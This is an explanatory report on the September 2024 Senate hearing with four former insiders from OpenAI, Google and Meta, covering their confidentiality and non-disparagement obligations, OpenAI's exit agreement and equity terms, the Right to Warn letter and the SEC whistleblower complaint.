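# Former AI Company Insiders Before the US Senate in September 2024: Their Legal Exposure, Preparation and Testimony, and What Followed

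## The hearing and its four witnesses

On 17 September 2024, four people who had worked inside or helped to govern OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath to a subcommittee of the United States Senate. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. At the hearing, titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives", the senators wanted to hear from people who had watched these companies make decisions about safety and no longer held a post in them. Such people know things that outsiders do not, but companies commonly require them to sign confidentiality agreements. The hearing is therefore a good case for studying how far someone who has left an AI company can use Congress to report a concern, and at what legal risk.

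### The subcommittee

In 2024 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its ranking member, the leading member from the minority party. Blumenthal's office counted the hearing as the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, the two-year term that began in January 2023, in its press release *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The first, in May 2023, had featured Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, an IBM executive and an academic critic of the industry. Blumenthal and Hawley had since drafted a framework for an AI law that would require licences for companies doing high-risk work, set up an independent oversight body and make developers liable for harm.

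Hawley said he wanted insiders because the executives who had testified earlier "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying". He said that the four new witnesses had less reason to give a favorable account, and that their testimony would let the senators begin to test the executives' promises. The quotation comes from *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), a lightly edited record of the hearing that the news site Tech Policy Press published the next day. The transcript garbles some names and phrases, so the witnesses' written statements are the safer source for exact wording.

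The hearing began at 2 p.m. in the Dirksen Senate Office Building. The video runs two hours and 13 minutes, according to Haggstrom's *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2024). Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account, lists seven senators who asked questions: Blumenthal, Hawley, Durbin, Kennedy, Klobuchar, Padilla and Blackburn. Several came and went because of Senate votes and other hearings.

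### The witnesses

Helen Toner is an AI policy researcher who helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in 2019. She also served from 2021 until November 2023 on the nonprofit board that governs OpenAI (Toner, 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). That month, the board dismissed Altman, he returned within days, and Toner left.

Toner was a director of OpenAI, never an employee. A director oversees the chief executive and depends heavily on what management chooses to tell the board. She worked full time at Georgetown throughout and did not train or test models. She could describe at first hand which safety procedures the executives reported and whether the board could rely on those reports. Press coverage sometimes blurred the distinction between directors and employees. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*,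 for instance, introduced the panel as former employees of the three companies. The distinction also matters legally, because a director's duty to keep confidences comes largely from the office itself, whatever else she may have signed.

Of the four witnesses, William Saunders had the most recent experience inside an AI laboratory. He worked at OpenAI for three years as a member of technical staff, on the team that became known as Superalignment, which looked for ways to keep control of AI systems more capable than the people supervising them. He resigned in February 2024, seven months before the hearing. Saunders (2024) wrote in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that he left because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions by itself about artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically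 valuable work.

Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, was a researcher at Microsoft before she joined Google in 2016. At Google, she started a team called Ethical AI and hired Timnit Gebru to lead it with her. She and her colleagues introduced "model cards", short documents describing an AI model's purpose and how well it performs for different groups of people. Mitchell (2024), in *Oversight of AI*, presented the cards as a way around an obstacle at Google, which gave promotions and raises to people who launched things, because a model card was a safety practice that people could launch.

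By the time of the hearing she had left Google but was still an industry insider, as chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), the official web page for the hearing, lists her only by her old Google title. Blumenthal introduced her as appearing "in her personal capacity", meaning that her employer was not answerable for her views. Her job was still relevant, and when another witness criticised Hugging Face during the hearing, he added that he did not expect her to answer for the company.

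That witness was David Evan Harris, who worked at Facebook and its parent Meta from 2018 to 2023. He served on the Civic Integrity team, which dealt with issues such as election interference, and on the Responsible AI team. Harris (2024) wrote in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* that neither team still existed in 2024. By then he was teaching at the University of California, Berkeley, and advising the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, for which he had helped write two state bills on election deepfakes. Of the four witnesses, he was the most openly involved in getting laws passed, and at the hearing he drew on that work about as much as on his years at Facebook.

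Blumenthal described all four as people who had left AI companies over concerns about the companies' commitment to safety. That description fits Saunders well but Toner only loosely, since she left in the aftermath of a boardroom fight. Mitchell and Harris did not tell the subcommittee why they had left. The panel was also one-sided. All four witnesses favoured regulation, and nobody was there to speak for OpenAI, Google or Meta, or to contradict the witnesses about what happened inside the companies.

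### How a Senate hearing works

The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) describes how committees usually choose and prepare witnesses. Committee staff look for suitable people and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter of invitation. Staff may meet the witness again before the hearing to answer questions and explain the procedure. Members of both parties generally draw up the witness list together. They may seek a range of opinions, but they are free to invite only people who hold a particular view.

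If someone declines, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear. Senate chairs usually need the ranking member's agreement to issue one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's current rules require either that agreement or a committee vote. Subpoenas are most common for investigative hearings.

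Whether a witness testifies voluntarily or under subpoena matters to someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because a subpoenaed witness can at least tell a former employer that the law required the testimony.

All four witnesses probably came by invitation, since nothing on the public record suggests that the senators subpoenaed anyone. The transcript, the official hearing page and the press release don't mention a subpoena. In her statement, Mitchell referred to the reasons why "I am invited today". Hawley thanked the witnesses for being willing to speak up, and Blumenthal closed by thanking them for having chosen to share what they knew. This doesn't quite prove that there was no subpoena, because committees sometimes issue one to a willing witness who wants the legal cover, and they don't have to announce it.

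A committee may serve a subpoena on a voluntary witness at the hearing itself, and a witness who then refuses to answer can face prosecution. *Deschler's Precedents*, a compilation of practice in the House of Representatives, cites a 1948 appeals court decision, *Dennis v. United States*, on this point. Blumenthal showed no wish to compel Toner to answer. He told her that he knew there were limits on what she could discuss publicly and that he respected them.

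Witnesses file a written statement before the hearing. The Senate minimum is one day ahead for nearly all committees, though many ask for two or three, according to the Congressional Research Service's other *Senate Committee Hearings* guide (2026), on testimony. Committees seldom limit the statement's length. Witnesses read out a shorter version at the hearing, and the full text goes into the record, as Blumenthal arranged here. Mitchell submitted 20 pages, including a glossary of common misunderstandings about AI. Harris attached a bundle of articles and reports, and Saunders appended an open letter from current and former AI company staff.

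Witnesses at a hearing have the most control over their written statements, because they have time to weigh each sentence and show a draft to a lawyer. When they answer questions, they must decide on the spot how much to disclose.

Before the four witnesses spoke, Blumenthal asked them to stand and swear to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth", which he called the subcommittee's custom. Most committees rarely require an oath when they are discussing legislation and use it more often in investigations. A sworn witness who knowingly lies about something material commits perjury. Swearing to tell "the whole truth" is slightly awkward for someone whose contract forbids telling all of it, but a witness can say openly that there are matters he or she cannot discuss, which withholds information without misleading anyone.

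Blumenthal then set five-minute rounds of questions, so each senator had five minutes in total to use on one witness or divide among the four. That is enough for a prepared question, often drafted by committee staff, and perhaps two follow-ups, but it is very little time to establish what happened on a particular date. Towards the end, Blumenthal was asking most of the questions and could let the witnesses talk for longer, and the subject of whistleblowing came up then.

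After the hearing, senators may also send witnesses questions for the record, which are asked and answered in writing. For a cautious insider, these are in some ways better than live questions because there is again time to take advice. The subcommittee has used them at comparable hearings. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), the printed record of an AI hearing one year earlier, includes witnesses' written answers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2025), the page for a hearing with two former Meta researchers, links to their written answers. The page for the 17 September 2024 hearing links only to the opening statements. It is unclear whether the senators sent no further questions or the answers were never posted there.

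### Five legal terms, and the difficulty they create

A *confidentiality agreement*, often called an NDA (non-disclosure agreement) in the industry, is a contract not to reveal an employer's non-public information. It normally continues after the job ends. Under such a contract, an engineer who left two years ago is still barred from describing the test results of an unreleased model.

A *non-disparagement clause* is a promise not to criticise a company, even with true and public facts. Someone who has signed one could break it by posting a critical newspaper article with the comment "this is right". OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign one, as Saunders told the senators.

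A *trade secret* is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The weights of OpenAI's GPT-4, the numbers that make the model work, are an obvious example. Most confidential information is more ordinary. A confidentiality agreement may cover the fact that a safety team was short of staff, even if that fact is not a trade secret.

A *protected disclosure* is a report that a person cannot legally be punished for making, because a statute covers both its content and its recipient. An employee who reports suspected securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission is protected, but one who only tells a friend is not. Toner pointed out that much of what worries AI insiders breaks no law, so they cannot tell whether existing statutes would protect them if they reported it.

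*Retaliation* means punishing someone for a disclosure, for example by firing them, suing them or taking away shares they have already earned. A company that fires a researcher a week after she writes to a regulator may well be retaliating, but this is hard to prove. Mitchell called it "trivial" for a company to retaliate and claim to be doing something else, because most American employees work "at will", so their employer can end the job without giving a reason.

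The witnesses were valuable to the Senate largely because they knew things that were not public, which insiders promise not to share. Toner told Hawley that she would elaborate as far as she could without breaching "any confidentiality obligations". Saunders attached a letter criticizing "broad confidentiality agreements" that stopped staff from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. Mitchell recalled having to work out alone when speaking up would break an NDA. Harris mentioned no such agreement at the hearing.

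Saunders wrote in his statement that for long periods OpenAI had security flaws that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" get around access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Senators could hardly have learned this from anyone but an insider, which made the warning worth hearing but could also bring it under a confidentiality agreement. Because this warning criticizes the company, a non-disparagement clause would cover it too. It is hard to see as the disclosure of a trade secret, since it does not describe the flaws or explain how to exploit them. Whether it was a protected disclosure depends on whether any statute covered that kind of warning when a former employee gave it to a Senate subcommittee in public.

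## What the witnesses had promised their companies, up to May 2024

Whether Saunders broke a promise by describing OpenAI's security flaws depends on what he had signed. OpenAI's employees signed a confidentiality agreement when they joined. When they left, the company asked them to sign an exit agreement that also banned them from criticising it. In May 2024 OpenAI released most former staff from that ban but still required confidentiality. Someone in Saunders's position could therefore criticise the company that September but could not disclose its confidential information.

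The wording is public because former employees gave their documents to Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox. On 17 May, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the exit agreement barred people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Vox published her second report on 22 May and added three versions of the documents a day later.

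### The exit agreement

The package OpenAI (2024) prepared for one employee who resigned that year consists of a letter and a "General Release" of 25 numbered paragraphs, two of them blank.

In paragraph 6 the employee gave up almost every legal claim against OpenAI over anything that had happened up to that date, including claims of retaliation, whistleblowing claims, and claims the employee did not yet know about. For example, a researcher who believed that OpenAI had withheld her bonus because she reported a safety problem could no longer sue over it after signing, unless the law prohibited waiving that claim. She could still file a charge with a government agency and give it information, but she had to waive any money she might receive as a result. The SEC complaint of that summer objected to terms of this kind.

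Paragraph 14 contains the non-disparagement clause. The employee promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated" to harm its reputation. The clause has no exception for true statements and no end date.

Former staff disagreed about how much criticism this covered. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interpreted paragraph 14 very broadly, partly because it also forbids interfering with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and staff. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, objected that this part was meant only to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships. Another former employee, who had signed, recalled assuming that OpenAI could not possibly mean to sue over a true and reasonable remark. That assumption may have been right,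 but it was risky for anyone deciding whether to speak to a reporter.

Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". The employee could show them to a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but was liable if any of those people disclosed them. Secrecy made the ban on criticism more effective, because outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

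Paragraph 11 sets out the penalties. An employee who broke the promises would have to compensate OpenAI for all the damage it suffered, with no upper limit, and pay its legal fees if OpenAI won. OpenAI could also take back the equity the employee had kept by signing. Most disputes would go to private arbitration in San Francisco, and the two sides would split the arbitrator's costs.

Paragraph 12 restated the duty of confidentiality and defined secret information very broadly. Along with trade secrets, computer programs and data, the definition covered "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies". A former employee needed written permission from OpenAI's chief operating officer to disclose any of it.

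The agreement does not mention Congress. The exceptions to its non-disparagement clause cover certain labour rights and compliance with the law or with a valid order from a court or authorised government agency. Anyone who received such an order had to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly. A senator's invitation is not such an order, though a subpoena might be one.

### The threat to equity

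OpenAI's employees had a strong reason to sign. The company was then worth about $80 billion, and its staff often received most of their expected pay as equity, in "units" that carried a share of profits. Under the standard schedule, a quarter of an employee's units vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Employees generally assumed that vested units were theirs to keep, like salary already paid.

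OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the rules of the holding company for this equity, made the units less secure than that. Altman signed it on 10 April 2023. Under section 7.5(c), anyone who left had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims". If they did not, OpenAI would cancel all their units, including vested ones, as of the day they left, and they would have to return any payments received on them since that day.

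The section mentions only a release of claims, which a new recruit could reasonably have taken to mean a routine promise not to sue. But it also let OpenAI decide whether the form of the release was acceptable, and the form OpenAI gave departing employees also contained the ban on criticism and the secrecy clause. In return, employees were allowed to keep equity they had already earned. Companies usually offer extra severance pay for such promises.

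The holding company's rules allowed employees 60 days to sign, but the exit agreement became void if they did not sign within seven. When one person asked for another week to review it, an OpenAI representative refused, according to Vox. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told by email that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

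One former employee refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer. In the new papers it then sent him, OpenAI no longer threatened to cancel his units, but warned that if he did not sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which OpenAI lets staff and former staff sell their equity. Section 7.9 of the holding company's rules lets the company decide who may participate. OpenAI's equity did not trade on a public market, so exclusion would have left him with units worth a great deal on paper and no dependable way to sell them.

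### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would act responsibly if it built AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement. In a profile later that year, TIME reported that about $2 million in equity was at stake.

In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity was hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If the equity was worth about $2 million and made up 85% of the total, the family had about $2.35 million and would have been left with about $350,000 without it. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he was not yet sure what he would say.

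He probably never lost the units, though he could not have known that when he refused. If his employment ended in April, the 60 days lasted until at least 31 May, and by then OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity.

By refusing to sign on departure, he avoided new obligations, but his earlier confidentiality agreement still applied, as it did to colleagues who had signed when they left. He pointed out in the same discussion that he had signed something on joining and was "still not completely free to speak".

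### OpenAI's withdrawal of the terms

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

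Piper's second report, for Vox, cast doubt on this account. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign within 60 days to keep vested units, and Altman had signed the holding company's rules. Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the clauses, since chief executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them in full. But when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

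On 22 May the company went further, promising to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. The next day it wrote to former staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of them. In its message, the company promised that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the recipient had signed.

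Vox documented threats by OpenAI to cancel or freeze people's units but no case in which the company carried one out, which supports the narrow claim that OpenAI never took equity back. The threats alone may have worked, since most of the former employees whose cases Vox examined gave in.

Several people who had received a notice replied to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, and the wording of their notices varied. One notice said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Another released its recipient from the non-disparagement clause and from a ban on recruiting OpenAI's staff, but from nothing else. OpenAI could go back on the first notice more easily than the second, because a company cannot easily reclaim a right it has given up. One former employee also noticed that the original agreement required both sides to sign any change, which left the legal status of an emailed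 notice unclear.

Another former employee wanted to announce the release, but the secrecy clause apparently still prohibited admitting that there had been anything to be released from. This person asked OpenAI for permission in writing and received it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed exit agreements and found only five who had publicly reported a release. Others may have stayed quiet because of the secrecy clause, so that count is a poor guide to how many people OpenAI wrote to.

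OpenAI kept its control over tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. Vox noted that this was not a commitment to include critics in every offer.

### What Saunders had signed

Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024, three months before OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements became public, and he signed one. In June he told TIME that he had done so to keep the right to sell his equity, and that OpenAI had since told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement. TIME did not date that message, but it probably arrived between 23 May, when OpenAI wrote to former staff, and the interview in early June.

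He said he might lose access to vested equity worth millions of dollars because he gave the interview. OpenAI had by then promised not to cancel units, but it still decided who could sell them.

Confidentiality agreements were the larger restriction. Saunders and Kokotajlo both told TIME that, even without non-disparagement agreements, broadly worded confidentiality agreements made it risky for employees to voice concerns in public. In August, four weeks before the hearing, Saunders spoke on the record to the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus about SB 1047, an AI safety bill with whistleblower protections that California's legislature was then considering. According to Marcus's paraphrase in *Scoop*, Saunders said that if the bill passed, future whistleblowers would at least be able to speak freely to the state's attorney general. Marcus explained that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on disparagement,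 but that confidentiality agreements could still cover much of what a whistleblower would need to say. His paraphrase of Saunders agrees with what Saunders had told TIME.

A former employee who replied to the LessWrong post went further, arguing that a confidentiality agreement already prohibits any criticism based on what someone saw inside a company, so a non-disparagement clause only adds a restriction on criticism based on public information. That is nearly right, but it leaves out opinions. When Saunders told the subcommittee that he had lost faith in OpenAI, he revealed no company secret, but OpenAI could have called the remark disparaging. Before the May notices, he might have lost his equity for saying so, but by September he could say it fairly safely.

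His statement about security is different, because it rested on inside knowledge. If the confidentiality agreement he signed on joining defined confidential information about as broadly as the exit agreement did, it covered the statement. The May notices did not change this. The exit agreement said that the earlier agreement stayed "in full force and effect", so he would still have been bound by the earlier one even if OpenAI had cancelled the whole exit agreement.

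### Toner's duty as a director

OpenAI wrote its exit agreement for employees, so Toner's main duty of confidentiality came from her seat on the board. American company law requires directors to be loyal to the organisation they serve, and courts generally treat confidentiality as part of that loyalty. The duty covers what a director learns in board meetings and from executives, and she still may not publish it after leaving the board.

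This kind of duty is less precise than a contract, with no list of forbidden subjects and no fixed penalty, so a former director has to judge for herself what is still confidential. A nonprofit board adds a complication, because its directors serve a mission rather than shareholders. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Toner could have argued that warning the Senate about weak oversight served that mission. The usual reply would be that only the board as a whole can decide what to disclose.

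No agreement on the terms of her departure appears to be public. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* suggested that she "may be subject" to a non-disparagement clause, but this assumed that OpenAI expected departing directors to sign what employees signed. The post also said that Holden Karnofsky, another former director, had not signed such an agreement.

Toner's conduct suggests that she had not signed one either. In December 2023, while the exit agreement was still in force for employees, she said publicly that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). In a much more detailed interview the following May, she said that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Either remark would have been a large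 risk for someone who had promised not to disparage OpenAI. OpenAI also had less to threaten her with, since its independent directors held no equity in the company. The "confidentiality obligations" she mentioned at the hearing could have come from a director's ordinary duty or from a contract.

### Mitchell and Harris

Mitchell's recollection about NDAs implies that she had signed one, but she did not describe its terms. Google dismissed her in February 2021, accusing her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents out of the company. She had openly criticized Google over the departure of Timnit Gebru, her co-author on a paper about the dangers of large language models.

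The dismissal would not normally have ended her duty of confidentiality, because such agreements usually apply however the job ends. It may have made her less likely to have promised not to criticise Google. Companies tend to obtain that promise in exchange for severance pay, which they have less reason to offer someone they are dismissing for misconduct, though her case may have been different. By 2024 she had been away from Google for more than three years, so much of what she knew about its unreleased products would have been out of date.

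Harris did not tell the subcommittee what he had signed at Meta. Large technology companies routinely require staff to sign confidentiality agreements, so he very probably owed Meta a duty of confidentiality. His testimony does not show whether he also signed an exit agreement, or whether any such agreement restricted criticism, but he did criticise the company openly at the hearing.

### The companies' reasons for secrecy

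AI companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential. A competitor that obtained the weights of GPT-4 would get for free a model that OpenAI had spent a great deal of money to build. Companies also hold users' private data, and an engineer who described a security flaw in detail could help someone exploit it.

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, made a different argument when he criticised the Right to Warn letter in June 2024. He wrote that safety work depends on trust and that colleagues need to know that "we will keep their confidences". If researchers expect their internal doubts to appear in a newspaper, they may stop writing them down, and the company would learn of problems later. TIME replied that this argument depends partly on OpenAI's leaders behaving responsibly, which the events of that spring had called into question. Outside evaluators also need to be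 trusted. One former OpenAI employee who had moved into that work wanted to be known for keeping agreements, so that AI companies would continue to share confidential information.

These arguments support confidentiality agreements but do little to justify a non-disparagement clause, which also covers public facts. They also do not require a definition of confidential information broad enough to include a company's staffing and philosophies. OpenAI could reasonably forbid Saunders to explain how to get around its access controls, but his statement did not explain how to do so.

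## Summer 2024: lawyers, the open letter, the SEC complaint and the senators' letters

When Vox published OpenAI's exit agreement in May 2024, former employees who wanted to criticise the company needed a lawyer to tell them what they could safely say, and someone in government willing to listen. By the September hearing, a Harvard professor had agreed to represent fifteen of them for free. Other insiders had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and eight members of Congress had written to Altman about how OpenAI treated staff who raised concerns.

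### Lawrence Lessig's clients

Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard and founded Creative Commons, an organisation that promotes public access to copyrighted work. He had represented Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents from Facebook. After Vox's report, he offered to represent Kokotajlo for free. Kokotajlo accepted, and when former colleagues contacted him, he gave them Lessig's name. In June 2024 the local news site Gazetteer SF reported that Lessig was representing 15 former OpenAI employees, up from 10 a week earlier.

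Lessig thought Kokotajlo was free to criticise the company. He argued that California law treats vested options as wages, so a company cannot take them back when someone leaves or make the person sign a new promise in order to keep them. The argument was strongest for someone like Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign anything on departure. By June OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's units, but Lessig still wanted the company to state clearly that his clients could speak without fear of a lawsuit. If it did not, he would consider suing or asking for new legislation.

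Lessig's clients still worried about their confidentiality agreements. He would not tell Gazetteer SF what advice he was giving them or how large a risk he thought Kokotajlo was taking. On the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, Kokotajlo said it was "tricky" to describe what was going wrong at OpenAI because he still owed the company confidentiality. When one of the hosts said that ordinary ChatGPT users had trouble seeing how it could end the world, Kokotajlo replied that people could understand the danger from public information alone. That answer kept him within his contract but gave listeners little reason to prefer an insider's warning to a well-informed outsider's.

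### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021, organised the letter.

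Seven people signed by name, including Saunders. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an organisation that supports people who raise concerns from inside AI companies. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was the only named signatory still working at either OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

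Saunders attached the full text to his Senate testimony. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over "risk-related concerns", and will not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise these concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
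3. It will support open criticism and let people take concerns about its technology to the public as well as to those bodies, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected".
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The wording about economic benefits was broad enough to cover tender offers, because OpenAI could hinder a vested benefit by stopping a critic from selling units, even if it kept its promise not to cancel them.

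The signatories conceded a lot to the companies by accepting protection for trade secrets. They did not say who would decide what counted as a trade secret, and a company would probably define the term more broadly than its critics would.

They also accepted that people should not release other confidential information unnecessarily and should first use the anonymous process once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public.

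Saunders's warning about security probably met the condition on trade secrets, but these further limits raise the question of whether he should have tried an internal channel first. OpenAI responded to the letter partly by pointing to its Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns. OpenAI says the hotline opened in April 2024, two months after Saunders resigned. The hotline also fell short of what the signatories had asked for, unless its reports could reach regulators and an independent organisation.

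The signatories did not list Congress among the bodies that should hear concerns. The principles would cover testimony at an open hearing, since that counts as telling the public. It is less clear whether they cover a private conversation with a senator's staff, because Congress is neither a regulator nor an independent technical body.

The principles would have bound only companies that chose to adopt them. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", but her statement did not commit it to any of the four principles. Google did not comment.

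### The complaint to the SEC

Other insiders consulted whistleblower lawyers. Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, wrote that "one or more" current or former employees had asked his Washington firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, whether OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were legal. The firm concluded that the agreements broke the law and filed a complaint with the SEC, asking it to investigate them and any misconduct they might have discouraged people from reporting. On 1 July 2024, the firm wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to press for quick action.

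On 13 July, The Washington Post reported on that letter, which it had obtained from a congressional source. The firm has kept its clients' identities confidential, and nothing on the public record connects any of the four hearing witnesses to the complaint.

The SEC regulates investments and has no particular responsibility for AI safety. It became involved because of Rule 21F-17, which it adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies as well as public ones. The SEC can act on a contract's wording without showing that the contract silenced anyone.

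KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the law firm's press release, lists four alleged defects in OpenAI's agreements.

- **No exception for the SEC in the ban on criticism.** An employee who reported that OpenAI had misled investors would be making a damaging statement about the company to a third party. Without an exception, she might reasonably think that the non-disparagement clause prohibited the report.
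- **Prior consent.** The complainants said that employees needed OpenAI's permission before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Asking for permission would warn the company that a report was coming and identify the person making it.
- **Secrecy about the agreements themselves.** If a contract contains an illegal term and also forbids the employee to reveal the contract, the SEC may never learn about the term.
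- **Waiver of awards.** The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. On a $10 million penalty, the award would be between $1 million and $3 million. Congress created these awards to encourage reports, and the complainants said that OpenAI made employees give them up.

The exit agreement Vox published supports the complaint on secrecy and on awards. Its support on prior consent is less clear, because the agreement required OpenAI's permission to disclose confidential information but also let employees give information to government agencies. OpenAI could argue that the second term resolved the problem with the first. The complainants could answer that an employee without a lawyer might not understand how the two terms interacted. They had also given the SEC other agreements, which are not public, so outsiders cannot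 fully judge this part of the complaint.

OpenAI responded that it had "made important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms". This addressed the ban on criticism but not the other three allegations. Kohn's firm also argued that correcting the documents should not spare OpenAI a penalty. There was a precedent in the SEC's first case under the rule, in 2015, when it penalised the engineering contractor KBR even though KBR agreed to fix a confidentiality statement it had used in internal investigations. Kohn says his firm filed that case.

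In its settlement, KBR agreed to tell employees that they needed no permission to report possible violations of federal law to government bodies, including Congress. An SEC order against OpenAI might have included similar wording. But the rule itself covers only communications with the SEC, so Saunders could not rely on it to protect what he told a Senate subcommittee.

The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, and to fine the company for each improper agreement. It also wanted OpenAI to tell all past and current employees that they had a right to report violations, and to correct what the firm called a culture of secrecy. The SEC had announced no action by the time of the hearing.

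Rule 21F-17 is useful because it applies before anyone has reported anything. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, pointed out that the federal bill of that name would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had already made a protected disclosure, but would not directly prohibit wording that discourages people from making one. They recommended adding a ban modelled on the SEC's rule.

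A large limitation of the SEC route is that concerns about AI may not be financial enough for the SEC to cover. Toner told the subcommittee that a potential whistleblower does not want to "take a guess" at whether they are. A report that OpenAI had lied to investors about its security would probably qualify, but a report that its security was poor might not.

### The letters from Congress

Three letters to Altman followed within four weeks of the Post's story. They requested information, which a company can legally decline to provide, and neither Blumenthal nor Hawley signed any of them. But they showed insiders which congressional offices were interested and put several of OpenAI's claims in writing before the hearing.

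Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, and four other senators sent OpenAI the first of the senators' letters on 22 July. It contained twelve questions, with answers due by 13 August (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). The senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked it to remove any other term that could penalise people who spoke publicly, such as its power to keep them out of tender offers. OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers requires them to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and the senators asked whether OpenAI followed the same practices itself.

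They also asked what OpenAI did to prevent foreign adversaries and others from stealing its models, and whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity. Saunders's testimony eight weeks later was directly relevant to both subjects.

Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July, almost two weeks early. He wrote that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research, NDTV reported. He also told the senators about the Integrity Line and said that the employee handbook prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency. He added that OpenAI had cancelled its non-disparagement terms in May and had sent staff another message in July.

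Kohn had already said that the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the effect of the old agreements. He wanted to know how OpenAI would persuade employees that it welcomed oversight, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). Kohn was speaking for his clients, but he had a point, because an employee who has believed for years that criticism could cost her equity may not change her mind after one email.

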